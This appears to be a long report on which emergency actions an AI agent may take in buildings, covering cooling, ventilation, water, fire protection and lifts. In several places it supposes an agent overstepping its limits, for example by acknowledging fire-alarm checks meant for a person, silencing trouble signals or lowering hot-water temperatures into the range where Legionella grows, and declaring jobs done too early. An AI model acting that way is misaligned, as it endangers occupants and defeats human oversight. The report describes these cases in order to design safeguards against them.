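Suppose a chiller trips but the pumps keep running, and the pipes and a storage tank hold 20 tonnes of water. That water can absorb a 1-megawatt heat load for about eight minutes while warming by 6°C. If the pumps also stop, the cold water no longer reaches the servers, and only the air and metal around the chips can absorb their heat.

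### How fast servers overheat

*Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* (Lin, Zhang and VanGilder), an older white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, estimates that the air in air-cooled halls can warm by 5°C a minute or more. In its model of a power cut in a 400-kilowatt hall, a generator restarts the fans and pumps after one minute, but the chiller needs 12 minutes to restart, and the hall stays too hot until about minute 17.

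Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* describes a case at the hosting company Hosting365, where a short circuit blew a fuse that the chillers depended on. The hall warmed by about 2°C a minute, and parts of it passed 40°C within 15 minutes. Staff found the cause within 10 minutes and had the chillers running within 20, but by then servers had begun to shut down. An agent might have found the fault sooner, but someone still had to replace the fuses. That took 10 minutes, during which the hall could have warmed by another 20°C.

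An agent that raises the supply air temperature to save energy can leave staff less time to respond to the next cooling failure. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* cites a study in which cabinets drawing 2.5 kilowatts lasted 3 minutes 15 seconds after a cooling failure when the supply air was at 18°C, but only 1 minute 15 seconds when it was at 24°C.

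The longest times come from a university laboratory, where Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues stopped the fans cooling 242 servers in an enclosed aisle. With the aisle doors shut, the air took about 46 minutes to approach the 32°C limit, because the servers could still pull cool air from under the floor. When the doors were opened after five minutes, it took 25. But the built-in air sensors in one server model, which made up more than half of the machines, made opening the doors look better, because hot air circulated inside those servers while the doors were shut and pushed the readings up to 42°C. An agent relying on these sensors might have told staff to open the doors, which would have left them 21 fewer minutes to respond. Separate sensors in the aisle and the processors' temperatures both showed that the doors should stay shut.

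Liquid cooling leaves far less time than air cooling. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research by the US-based society of heating and cooling engineers, reports that liquid-cooled servers at full load had to slow down about 30 seconds after losing coolant flow. It puts the comparable time for air-cooled servers at 5 to 10 minutes. The liquid-cooling measurements covered servers of up to 160 watts, and ASHRAE wants tests on single chips of up to 1,000 watts. As of late 2025, it knew of no published data on how fast the liquid can safely warm.

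Vendors give even shorter times. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) warns that dense systems reach critical temperatures within seconds, and Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* says a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second once the pumps stop. Vertiv sells backup power for those pumps, so it has an interest in quoting a low figure. But a single chip has very little mass, and the larger modules around it warm more slowly. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), on data centres in space, calculates that a 25-kilogram module producing 5 kilowatts would warm by 0.4°C a second and use up a 25°C margin in about a minute. It recommends that hardware cut the power within seconds, because moving computing jobs elsewhere takes too long to protect the chips.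 This also makes sense for data centres on Earth.

The planning agent that Vyas and colleagues tested took 33 to 52 seconds per fault, which is fast enough for most air-cooled halls but too slow for a liquid-cooled rack that has lost its flow. The agent can still help the liquid-cooled racks that are running, but it has to adjust valves carefully. Racks on one coolant distribution unit (CDU) compete for the same flow, as *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains, and opening a valve too quickly can send a damaging pressure surge through the pipes.

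Often the best thing an agent can do is reduce the heat that equipment produces. When an Amazon Web Services data centre in Virginia overheated in May 2026, engineers slowed services and sent customers' traffic to other sites, Futurism reports. They were still working to bring more cooling online the next morning. An agent could start slowing or moving jobs within a minute if the owner had agreed beforehand which ones it may slow or move.

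### Ventilation that protects people

A ventilation failure makes an office stuffy, but in rooms that rely on airflow for safety it can endanger people. A hospital isolation room for a patient with tuberculosis removes more air than it supplies, so that air flows in from the corridor and germs don't leak out. US practice calls for a pressure difference of at least 2.5 pascals and, in new rooms, 12 air changes an hour. Hospitals keep rooms for patients with weak immune systems at a higher pressure than the corridor, to keep germs out. In laboratories, fume cupboards draw toxic vapour away from the people using them.

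An agent that monitors only temperature could do serious harm in rooms used by infectious patients, even while every comfort reading looked normal. If a chiller trips, the agent might slow fans across the hospital to save cooling. In a room with n air changes an hour and evenly mixed air, clearing 99% of airborne particles takes 60 × ln(100) ÷ n minutes. Halving the rate from 12 air changes to 6 therefore raises the clearance time from 23 minutes to 46. A cleaner who entered half an hour after an infectious patient left would be breathing air that had not yet cleared, although the hospital's procedures assume it is clean by then.

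If an isolation room's exhaust fan fails while its supply fan keeps running, the room pushes contaminated air into the corridor. Fixed logic should immediately start a standby exhaust fan or stop the supply fan, and a local alarm should warn the staff. The agent can help with slower problems, such as a clogging filter that has reduced the pressure difference over three weeks. It can also tell the ward which other isolation rooms are free.

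The agent also needs data on which rooms share a cooling plant. Warmer chilled water removes less moisture from the air, so a higher chilled-water setpoint that suits the offices can leave an operating theatre on the same plant too humid. The person who approves such a change should know what is happening in the theatre, which a facilities engineer may not. AI controllers have had trials in data centres, offices, hotels and large cooling plants, but those trials don't show whether an agent can safely control the airflow in an isolation room.

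### The CyrusOne failure

In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, halted the markets of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than ten hours. CME had sold the building to CyrusOne in 2016 and leased space there. The trouble started the day before Thanksgiving, when staff and contractors switched the cooling towers to a winter operating mode. They had not followed the protocol, according to Bloomberg's account of a confidential report, carried in Carrier Management. CyrusOne said more specifically that they had not followed the standard procedure for draining the towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The cooling system became overloaded and temperatures rose. Neither account identifies the step that went wrong.

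CyrusOne first told its clients about a problem at 4:19 a.m. Central time on Thanksgiving Day, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME announced the halt at 8:41 that evening, more than 16 hours later. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that the temperature inside had passed 38°C by then, despite the cold outside. CME said the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and eventually led several chillers to fail. The site never lost power, and CyrusOne restarted some chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment.

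CME could have moved to a backup site near New York. It decided against this because it expected a short outage based on the information it had, and because the move was complex and would itself have interrupted trading.

### Where help would have mattered

The cheapest protection on the day of the changeover would have been a fixed rule, enforced by an interlock, that no tower can be taken out of service unless the others can carry the load. Industry executives told Bloomberg that the incident shows what happens when a site lacks basic automatic temperature controls and automation that can override human lapses. A second person with the written procedure might also have caught the error, although the British nuclear operator's experience with two-person checks suggests that this is less dependable. An agent could have compared each step with the procedure, but only if sensors reported the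 valve positions, which they may not do in a building about twenty years old.

By 4:19 a.m. people knew something was wrong, so detecting the fault would have added little. An agent might have been more useful during the day, by calculating whether the remaining cooling could carry the load when the markets reopened that evening. It could also have pointed out that temperatures began to rise after the change to the towers. The staff may well have worked that out themselves, but the public accounts don't describe their reasoning.

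An agent with authority to act could have made the failed remedies worse. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* describes how a chiller restarted when the water is too hot can build up too much pressure and shut down again within minutes. It isn't public whether this happened at Aurora, but an agent that restarts chillers as soon as they trip could easily cause it. Blocking restarts above a fixed water temperature and limiting their number would prevent the crudest version of this mistake. If the first remedy fails, an engineer who did not choose it should approve the next one, because the person who chose it may keep defending the original diagnosis.

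CME's decision to wait was a business judgment that depended on a forecast. It may have been reasonable at first, even though it looks foolish in hindsight. Suppose moving to the backup site would stop trading for two hours, and there is a 90% chance that the cooling returns in half an hour and a 10% chance that it takes ten hours. The expected wait is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.45 hours, so waiting is better than moving. But if the cooling is still off after an hour, the exchange should move, because the remaining wait is now nine hours.

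Repeated assurances that a repair is close make this switch hard, because each one seems to justify waiting a little longer. CME kept telling its clients that a fix would come in the "near term". A deadline set in advance would have helped, and software could have held people to it. An agent could also have updated the forecast from the temperature readings instead of relying on CyrusOne's expectations. But only CME could decide to move the market, since a botched transfer could have done more damage than the halt.

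### What AI has done in working cooling plants

The best-known example is Google's use of AI to cool its data centres. In 2016 the AI recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and applied. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without that work. By 2018 the AI controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and sent its choice to the plant.

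Google gave it eight safety mechanisms. Two filter the AI's choices. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence, and both the AI and the local control system check each action against safety limits. Another mechanism keeps the AI in constant communication with the plant. The other five are for taking control away from the AI. Software monitors it for breaches of the limits, switches automatically to a neutral state if one occurs, and makes the transfer smooth. Conventional rules then run the plant, and operators can override the AI at any time.

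By Google's own figures, the energy saving grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, compared with the plants' past performance. That comparison can include the effects of other improvements. Google had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility in Google's earlier claim of a 40% saving from the 2016 recommendations.

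Luo and colleagues ran a fairer test with Trane, a maker of building controls, using a similar AI on the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's conventional rules ran the plant on alternate days, so both had similar weather. Compared with the rules, the AI cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other, and kept within the comfort limits about as often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats this as two field experiments, which is weaker evidence than a lasting rollout.

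A language model has also controlled the air conditioning in a real office, with people checking it. In *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 chose temperatures for seven units in a Yokohama office every two hours. The experiment spanned about seven and a half weeks, including a gap of more than two weeks and the days when ordinary controls ran the units for comparison. Energy use fell by up to 48% and comfort improved, but the baseline was an easy one to beat, an automatic mode that held 23°C all day.

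The safeguards in Yokohama matter as much as the savings. The prompt limited settings to between 18°C and 26°C, the system used the most frequent of ten answers, and operators double-checked the settings. In preliminary tests with invented room temperatures, GPT-4 had ranked the rooms' cooling needs consistently in only about 30% of trials. In the office, the version without a floor-plan image could switch off a unit while people were sitting near it, because they had sent no feedback. During an incident, an agent that assumes a room is empty because nobody has sent feedback could make a dangerous mistake. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* concludes that the evidence supports using language models to handle information and workflows, but not yet as autonomous controllers.

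Later results are encouraging but scattered. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14% to 21% from learned control in a production data centre in 2025. Phaidra ran trials of its controller on NVIDIA and CoreWeave machines with real workloads, and said in March 2026 that CoreWeave was extending the controller across its liquid-cooled data centres. This is a vendor's announcement, but it suggests that a demanding customer was satisfied. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes this kind of control in large data centres as at an early stage.

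Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about their own hotel system in *From Data to Valves*. In November 2026 the system was running in shadow mode on 104 air-conditioning units, choosing valve positions but not moving the valves. They argue that a 60-day replay of recorded data can show that a controller is fit to take over, but only a live pilot can show that it does better than the existing one.

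### Why saving energy is weak evidence for handling a fault

The AI that Luo and colleagues tested ran on alternate days for three months and could have made about 13,000 decisions at each site, almost all of them while the plant was working. Google's nine months of operation also came almost entirely from a working plant. When something went wrong at Google, the design called for the AI to hand control to conventional rules, so a good safety record is partly due to those rules.

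A controller also learns little about actions that rarely appear in its data. At Luo and colleagues' sites, the data came from fixed rules that had repeated the same actions for months, and the AI at first ignored the effect of its own actions when it predicted energy use. The team had to choose the AI's inputs by hand and train it on data from experiments. An AI can reasonably experiment with temperature setpoints, but nobody would let it trip chillers in an occupied building to collect data.

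The trial also didn't test whether the AI could decide how many chillers to run. Luo and colleagues left that to hand-written rules and let the AI adjust the rest. The decision requires predicting the load well ahead, since a chiller shouldn't turn on and off more than once every two hours. After a chiller trips, the first question is usually whether to start another. The AI's advantage also shrank in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was near its maximum and there were fewer choices left. A plant that has just lost a chiller faces similar limits.

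Bad data are another problem. Luo and colleagues found sensors that were stuck, jumped suddenly or gave impossible values. Automatic checks caught many of these errors, but the team found some only by watching the AI closely or noticing that the building's system had removed it from control. They also had to write 59 limits on the AI's actions, and some combinations of limits left it with no permitted action. A cooling or ventilation fault also changes conditions abruptly, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites field evidence that performance declines as conditions change.

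Limits that make a controller safe on an ordinary day can make it too slow in an emergency. Ali and colleagues let their controller move a valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so opening it from 20% to 100% takes eight moves over at least 35 minutes. That is sensible for a hotel room, but a server hall could overheat in a fraction of that time. Loosening the limit for emergencies would be risky, since the agent would then decide when an emergency exists. A separate fixed rule that opens the valve at a set temperature is better.

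Phaidra's trials come closer to an incident, because the heat load rose within seconds. They are reasonable evidence that its controller can handle a sudden disturbance while the pumps and sensors work, but they don't show what it does when a pump fails. Phaidra also promotes its controller as a way to run the cooling water warmer, since operators would no longer need to overcool as a precaution. But overcooling also gives operators more time to respond when the cooling stops. Before running the water warmer, an owner should work out how many seconds of response time would be lost.

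The table below assumes that equipment protection, ventilation interlocks and power cut-offs on liquid-cooled racks work without the agent.

| Action | Level of authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn staff and tenants that cooling capacity is falling, and contact deputies if nobody answers | Act and report | An early warning costs little, and people may need hours to prepare |
| Start a standby pump or chiller in place of one that has stopped | Act and report | Minutes matter and sensors can confirm the result, provided a local switch shows that nobody is at the machine |
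| Slow or move computing jobs on an agreed list | Act and report | This cuts the heat at once, and the owner has already accepted the effect |
| Raise office setpoints to save cooling for a server hall | Act unless vetoed in time | The harm is discomfort, if the change can't reach clinical rooms or laboratories |
| Estimate when cooling will return | Recommend only | A confident but wrong forecast can delay a move to a backup site |
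| Restart a chiller that has tripped | Act after sign-off | The cause may remain, and hot water can trip it again |
| Drain a cooling tower or change its operating mode | Act after sign-off | A mistake can overload the whole plant, and standing water can breed Legionella bacteria |
| Run the cooling water warmer to save energy | Act after sign-off | It shortens the time available in the next failure |
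| Move a critical service to a backup site | Act after sign-off | Only the service's owner can weigh the interruption against the wait |
| Change airflow or pressure in an isolation room, operating theatre or laboratory | Barred | People can be infected or poisoned while the temperature looks normal |
| Override the power cut-off on a rack that has lost its coolant | Barred | The chips can overheat before anyone could correct the mistake |

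## What can an agent do about water, fire protection and lifts?

Mistakes with water, fire protection and lifts can stay hidden for much longer than mistakes in cooling, which usually show on a thermometer within minutes. In these systems an agent can reach its target reading and still put people in danger. For example, a building's sensors don't detect bacteria in a warm pipe, and a closed sprinkler valve causes no trouble until there is a fire.

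### Leaks, lost pressure and backflow

A leak shows up as flow when nobody should be using water, such as 50 litres a minute through an office's meter at 3 a.m. If an engineer takes ten minutes to answer the phone, another 500 litres leak out. That is a good reason to let an agent close the valve on that branch and report it, provided the valve has a motor and supplies nothing that needs water overnight. The meter reading then shows whether the flow has stopped. But a cooling tower refilling itself can look like a leak, and cutting off its water could trip the chillers, so the owner should list in advance which valves the agent may close.

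Loss of pressure is harder to deal with because it can contaminate drinking water. A pressure of 1 bar supports a column of water about 10 metres high. If a burst main cuts the pressure at street level from 4 bar to 1 bar, water above 10 metres starts to fall back, and the pipes up there suck in whatever is at an open end, such as cleaning fluid from a bucket with a hose in it. One-way valves normally prevent this backflow, but they wear out. An agent that responds to low pressure by running the booster pumps harder can make things worse, because the pumps lower the pressure in the main further. A fixed cut-out should stop the pumps before that happens.

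Once pressure returns after a water main breaks, the gauge reads normal even if the water isn't clean. *Controlling Legionella in Potable Water Systems*, guidance from the US public health agency CDC, recommends flushing the pipes after a break. A person should decide when people may drink the water again.

### How a lower setpoint breeds bacteria

Legionella bacteria grow in warm water and cause Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia that can kill. People catch it by breathing in contaminated mist. When several people in one building fall ill, the source is usually the hot-water system, according to the NYC Health Department's *Legionnaires' Disease*.

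Temperature is the main defence. CDC recommends storing hot water above 60°C and keeping it above 49°C as it circulates. HSE's *Hot and cold water systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, also sets 60°C for storage, and wants the water to reach 50°C at the tap within a minute, or 55°C in healthcare buildings. Roman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Water Heater Type, Temperature Setting, Operational Conditions, and Insulation Affect Ecological Niches*, give the growth potential at each temperature:

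| Water temperature | Potential for Legionella growth |
|---|---|
| Below 25°C | None (CDC warns of possible growth from 20°C) |
| 25 to 32°C | Low |
| 32 to 38°C | Moderate |
| 38 to 47°C | Very high |
| 47 to 50°C | Moderate |
| 50 to 55°C | Very low |
| Above 55°C | None |

Suppose an owner tells an agent to save energy. Heating water can account for 17% to 39% of a building's energy costs, according to *Foresight 2035*, a 2025 review by Legionella researchers, so the agent lowers the hot-water setpoint from 60°C to 48°C. The showers still feel hot, and the BMS raises no alarm because the tank reaches its new setpoint.

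Roman and colleagues measured water temperatures in a tank and its pipes at that setting. When a pump kept hot water circulating, as is common in large buildings, 94% of the water was in the very-high-risk temperature range, compared with 26% without the pump. At 66°C, all the water in the circulating system stayed above 55°C. These figures don't measure infections. Warm water makes Legionella growth possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Roman and colleagues had tried for years to establish the bacteria in their test rigs without success.

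Evidence from real buildings suggests there is little room to save energy by lowering hot-water temperatures. *Foresight 2035* describes a clinic where a cut from 60°C to 57°C led to more Legionella, except where a chemical disinfectant was in use. It also cites an analysis of more than 290,000 samples that put the threshold for problematic growth at 53°C. One new British hospital has run its hot water at 42°C to 43°C, with an estimated energy saving of 33% and no positive results in 1,600 samples over six years. But that hospital used copper-silver disinfection and flushed every outlet from the day it opened. An 870-bed hospital that lowered its existing system to 50°C found Legionella in more than half its samples, despite disinfection.

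If an agent lowers the hot-water setpoint, someone could easily fall ill before routine sampling detects Legionella. Suppose a monthly sample taken on 1 March is clean and the agent lowers the setpoint the same day. Legionella can multiply a hundredfold within a few weeks. Symptoms usually appear 2 to 14 days after infection, so someone infected in the shower on 20 March would probably fall ill between 22 March and 3 April. The laboratory would receive the next sample on 1 April and might need until the middle of the month to grow any bacteria in it.

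Restoring the hot-water setpoint doesn't undo the damage, because Legionella survives in the slime on pipe walls. CDC advises against trying to kill it with a burst of very hot water, since this often fails and the bacteria soon return. Higher temperatures can also scald people where no mixing valve cools the water near the tap. *Flushing as a Control Measure for Legionella spp* notes that US guidance recommends setting water heaters at about 49°C to prevent scalds and save energy. A language model trained on a lot of household advice might wrongly apply that setting to a hospital.

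Energy-saving controllers can weigh the risk of bacteria against other goals, such as using less energy. Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters*, tested one in an occupied house in Indiana. Every five minutes it chose a setpoint between 43.3°C and 60°C, and it used 37% less energy than a constant 60°C would have. The controller added a penalty to its calculation when the planned average tank temperature fell below 48.8°C, but it could still choose a lower temperature if the benefits outweighed the penalty. The researchers also switched the penalty off during and just after heavy use, because it made the controller overheat the tank. This approach may be acceptable in one house, but it would be reckless in a hospital. Switching heaters off when electricity is scarce carries a similar risk, and *Compromised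 Effectiveness of Thermal Inactivation of Legionella pneumophila in Water Heater Sediments* recommends doing so only with compensating measures, such as a higher temperature the rest of the time.

Software outside the agent should therefore enforce the minimum temperatures in the building's water safety plan. Sign-off would add little protection, because the engineer would see an energy saving and a comfortable tap temperature. An owner who wants to run cooler water, as the British hospital does, should change the plan with a specialist's help and test the water often.

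### The Harlem outbreak

Cooling towers can infect people who never enter the building, because their mist drifts over the surrounding streets. In July and August 2025, an outbreak of Legionnaires’ disease in Central Harlem, New York, made 118 people ill and killed seven. *Outbreak of Legionnaires’ Disease Associated with Cooling Tower Systems in Central Harlem* (McGibbon, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes the city's investigation. Health department software gave the first warning when it found eight positive tests in medical records, all from patients with addresses within a 1-kilometre radius. Staff sampled 43 cooling tower systems within days. Genetic tests matched bacteria from two of the systems to bacteria from patients, but could not show whether one or both had caused the outbreak.

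One of the two towers stood on a construction site, and nobody had registered it with the city. Its operators had neglected routine checks and skipped Legionella tests. The health department found it only because some health department staff knew about the new building. An agent would have had the same difficulty finding the tower, since it can monitor only the equipment on its list.

The other tower belonged to Harlem Hospital, which had followed the rules. According to the NYC Health Department's *New York City Health Department Closes Investigation of Central Harlem Legionnaires’ Disease* (2025), the tower had tested negative in March and June, and the hospital had fully disinfected it on 2 July. But McGibbon and colleagues found three periods in June and July when the disinfectant was below target for two readings in a row, until a routine dose restored it. The city requires three readings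 a week, and at that rate the two readings would be two or three days apart. An agent could have requested an extra dose after the first low reading. Nobody can say whether that would have prevented infections, because the amount of Legionella needed to infect someone is unknown.

One culture method found Legionella in the city's sample from the hospital's tower, but another did not. So an agent should not treat one negative result as proof that a tower is safe.

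In the summer of 2026, another outbreak, on the Upper East Side, caused 94 cases and 11 deaths, and the NYC Health Department found live Legionella in 59 of the 183 towers it tested there. After the Harlem outbreak, the city government had proposed tests every 30 days instead of every 90, but *Foresight 2035* warns that even monthly tests can easily miss rapid growth. The disinfectant readings between tests are therefore very important, and an agent can check them well.

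### Chemical dosing

Dosing pumps add chemicals to cooling towers, boilers, swimming pools and some hospitals' drinking water. Too little disinfectant lets bacteria grow, and too much can burn or poison people.

The best-known dosing scare happened at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, on 5 February 2021. An operator saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that reduces acidity, jump from 100 to 11,000 parts per million, and immediately changed it back. The local sheriff blamed a hacker. Two years later, CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reported that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. The former city manager said the employee who caught the change had probably caused it. WaterISAC, the water industry's security information centre, had suggested early on that someone might have meant to type 110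 or 111 and left extra zeros in.

The public was probably never in much danger. The sheriff estimated that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the distribution system, with quality checks on the way, as WaterISAC's *Malicious Actor Compromises U.S. Water Treatment Plant, Changes Chemical Level* reports. City officials also said acidity alarms would have alerted staff in time, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021).

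A physical limit works equally well against a hacker, a typing error and an AI agent, so an owner can learn from Oldsmar without knowing who was responsible. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* recommends limiting the size of the chemical pump and its tank. The Oldsmar setting was 110 times the normal one. If the pump can deliver only twice the normal dose at full speed, the water gets at most twice the normal dose, whatever the command. A small tank gives weaker protection. If it holds one day's supply and the pump is powerful enough to reach the Oldsmar setting, dosing stops after 13 minutes because the tank is empty, but the whole day's supply is already in the water.

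Neither limit helps if the dose is too low, so the system also needs an independent low-level alarm. Another interlock should stop the dosing pump when the water stops flowing, or concentrated chemical will collect in the pipe.

The operator at Oldsmar had noticed someone logging in remotely that morning but wasn't concerned, because colleagues often did so. An agent that adjusts the dose every few minutes would make an abnormal change even harder to notice. The agent should make few changes, in fixed steps, and report each one.

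### When closing a valve turns off the sprinklers

Suppose a pipe bursts above a third-floor office at 3 a.m. The agent detects the flow, finds a basement valve labelled "domestic cold water" on the drawings and closes it. The leak stops and the meter reads zero, but sprinklers throughout the building have also lost their water supply because a contractor connected them to the same pipe years ago.

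Closed valves are the main reason sprinklers fail. NFPA (2017), the US association that writes many fire safety standards, found that sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to set them off, and that someone had shut the system off in 59% of the failures. The sprinklers were therefore off in about one in 21 of these fires (59% of the 8% in which they failed). NFPA Journal (2022) reports the same 92% for fires from 2015 to 2019, with shut-offs still the most common cause of failure.

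Before anyone closes a valve like this one, five things need an answer:

1. **Has a sprinkler opened?** A single sprinkler can release about 80 litres a minute, which on a meter looks like a burst pipe. In 77% of the fires where sprinklers operated, only one did. An agent that closed the valve would be turning off the water on a fire. The absence of an alarm is not enough at first, because the US fire alarm code, NFPA 72, allows up to 100 seconds between the first flow from a sprinkler and the alarm, as NFPA Journal (2022) explains. A fast agent could close the valve before the alarm had sounded.
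2. **What else does the valve feed?** Besides sprinklers, it may supply fire hoses, emergency showers or the cooling plant. Someone should have traced the pipe on site, because the drawings may be wrong.
3. **Would a smaller valve do?** A valve on the third-floor branch might stop the leak and leave the sprinklers on. Utah Division of Risk Management (2026) tells staff to keep as many sprinklers in service as possible.
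4. **What is the water reaching?** A wet carpet can wait for a person to arrive, but water running toward live switchgear may not.
5. **How long will the repair take, and who will reopen the valve?** If sprinklers will be off for more than ten hours in a row, The Code Coach's *How to implement sprinkler impairment* (2016) lists four options, at least one of which is mandatory: evacuating the area, posting a fire watch (people who patrol for signs of fire), arranging a temporary water supply, or removing sources of ignition and limiting fuel.

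Sprinkler shutdowns have to be reported to the fire department, the alarm monitoring company, the insurer, the building's owner or manager, and the supervisors on the affected floors. They also need to hear when protection is back, as the Iowa Department of Inspections, Appeals, and Licensing procedure requires. An agent is well suited to this job because it can contact everyone within a minute, keep calling those who don't answer, and keep the incident open until someone has checked the valve.

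But a person should close the valve. The State of Minnesota requires a tag on the closed valve and a physical check after reopening, so someone has to go there anyway, and closing it remotely saves only the time they take to arrive. Official procedures mostly assume planned work, with spare parts ready before the shutdown. In a burst, the person may have to close the valve first and have the agent make the calls afterwards. To let the agent act alone at night, the owner can fit motorised valves to branches that feed only taps and toilets.

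### Fire alarms and the three-minute investigation

Fire protection systems already act without human sign-off. The control panel sounds the alarm and also switches a set of relays. NFPA's *A Guide to Fire Alarm Basics* shows relays for fire doors, smoke control and lifts. Many fire doors are held open by magnets, and the relay cuts the magnet's power so that the door swings shut. An agent could not do any of this faster or more reliably.

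An agent could interfere with the fire panel, probably while trying to help. When the panel stops the ventilation fans to keep smoke from spreading, the BMS may report them as failed. An agent instructed to restore ventilation could then restart them and blow smoke into the escape routes. The panel therefore needs a wired interlock that keeps the fans off even if the BMS commands them to start.

An agent could also defeat the reminders that get faults repaired. A trouble signal warns of a defect in the alarm system itself, such as a broken wire. Staff may silence it, but it has to sound again at least every 24 hours until someone fixes the fault, according to training slides in the Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *Sprinkler and Fire Alarm Acceptance Testing*. The repeated signal prompts repairs because it annoys people, so an agent that silenced it every night would remove the pressure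 to fix the fault. The agent would be more useful following up on the repair, or noticing that smoke detectors are still off two days after a contractor finished sanding the floor below them.

False alarms do create a real need for human judgment, and NFPA 72 has an option for it called the positive alarm sequence. Electrical Contractor's *Purposefully delayed fire alarm notification* describes how it works:

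1. A detector signals the panel, but the evacuation alarm stays silent at first.
2. Someone has 15 seconds to acknowledge the signal at the panel. If nobody does, the alarm sounds.
3. After an acknowledgement, trained staff have 180 seconds to find the cause and reset the system. If they don't reset it in time, the alarm sounds.

If a second detector signals a fire during the investigation, the alarm sounds immediately. People can therefore delay an evacuation by at most 195 seconds unless they cancel it.

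On the scale of authority, this is "act unless a person vetoes within a set time", but here, if nobody responds, the result is an evacuation, which is inconvenient but safe. The arrangement is stricter than most sign-off procedures for AI agents. It requires someone awake and near the panel, and it sends people to look at the room instead of a screen. A building can use it only with the approval of the local fire authority, and NFPA Journal adds that it needs a detailed response plan.

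An agent that acknowledged the signal would defeat the purpose of this design, because the acknowledgement is meant to show that a person is there. If software supplied it, the building would lose up to three minutes of warning with nobody investigating. The agent can instead send the investigators to the right detector by the shortest route and tell them, for example, that the kitchen next door set it off twice last month. It should present the kitchen as only a possible cause, since people who expect a false alarm may not look very hard for a fire.

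Vendors are connecting these systems more closely. Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026) reports that Honeywell Technologies plans to release a new version of its Niagara software in early 2027 that links heating, fire, security and access control systems from any vendor. Shared data could help in a fire, for instance by showing which doors are locked. An owner who connects an agent to such a platform should let it read the fire system's data but give it no means of sending commands to that system.

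### Lifts

A lift has a chain of safety switches that check, among other things, that the doors are locked and the car is not moving too fast. If any switch opens, the motor automatically loses power and the brake stops the car. Passengers may then be stuck between floors, frightened but usually safe.

Rescuing people from a stuck lift is often more dangerous than the breakdown itself. If someone forces the doors open while the car is between floors, a passenger who climbs down can slip through the gap under the car and fall down the shaft. The car may also move while someone is halfway out. Only a lift technician, building staff trained for it or the fire service should release passengers. Rescuers typically tell the passengers to keep away from the doors, switch off and lock the power supply, release the brake in short bursts until the car is level with a floor, and then open the doors.

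An untrained person may not expect a lightly loaded lift car to go up when the brake opens. The counterweight usually balances the car plus about half its maximum load, so in a lift rated for 1,000 kilograms it is about 500 kilograms heavier than the empty car. With one 80-kilogram passenger on board, it is still about 420 kilograms heavier than the car and passenger together.

An agent can shorten trapped passengers' wait without operating the lift. It can detect that a car has stopped between floors, call the lift company, call the fire service if the company is too far away, and tell staff which shaft to go to. A person should answer the passenger's emergency call, because the caller may be having a heart attack or be unable to speak clearly. The agent should keep the incident open until someone on site confirms that everybody is out. Software agents in Fu and colleagues' tests often declared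 a job finished too early, and passengers may be unwell even if the lift is running again.

Some lift companies can clear minor faults remotely, which is reasonable when the car is empty and level with a floor and a technician has looked at the fault code. An agent should not do this alone, because the load sensor may miss a small child, or a mechanic may be on the roof of the car and have forgotten to press the stop switch there that blocks all remote commands. If the car is occupied or between floors, or a safety switch has tripped, the agent should have no way to move the lift. Remote approval adds little in these cases, because the approver sees the same data as the agent. The agent should also have no way to put lifts back into service after a fire alarm has sent them to their assigned floor, which is a decision for the fire service.

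The table assumes that backflow valves, dosing limits, the fire alarm panel and the lifts' safety switches work without the agent.

| Action | Level of authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Close a valve on an agreed list to stop a leak | Act and report | Minutes matter, a meter confirms the result, and staff have checked that the valve feeds no fire protection |
| Give a cooling tower one extra standard dose of disinfectant after a low reading | Act and report | Bacteria can grow while people wait, and the pump's size and a daily limit cap the dose |
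| Tell everyone concerned that sprinklers are off, and keep the incident open until they are back on | Act and report | A needless call costs little, and a forgotten valve can cost lives |
| Call for help when a lift stops between floors | Act and report | Passengers may be ill, and calling doesn't move the lift |
| Take an empty, faulty lift out of service at a floor | Act unless vetoed in time | The harm is usually inconvenience, but a hospital may need the lift for a patient |
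| Suggest what set off a fire alarm | Recommend only | Staff still have to look, and a wrong guess can delay an evacuation |
| Close a valve on a shared main that feeds no fire protection | Act after sign-off | The agent may not know who depends on the water |
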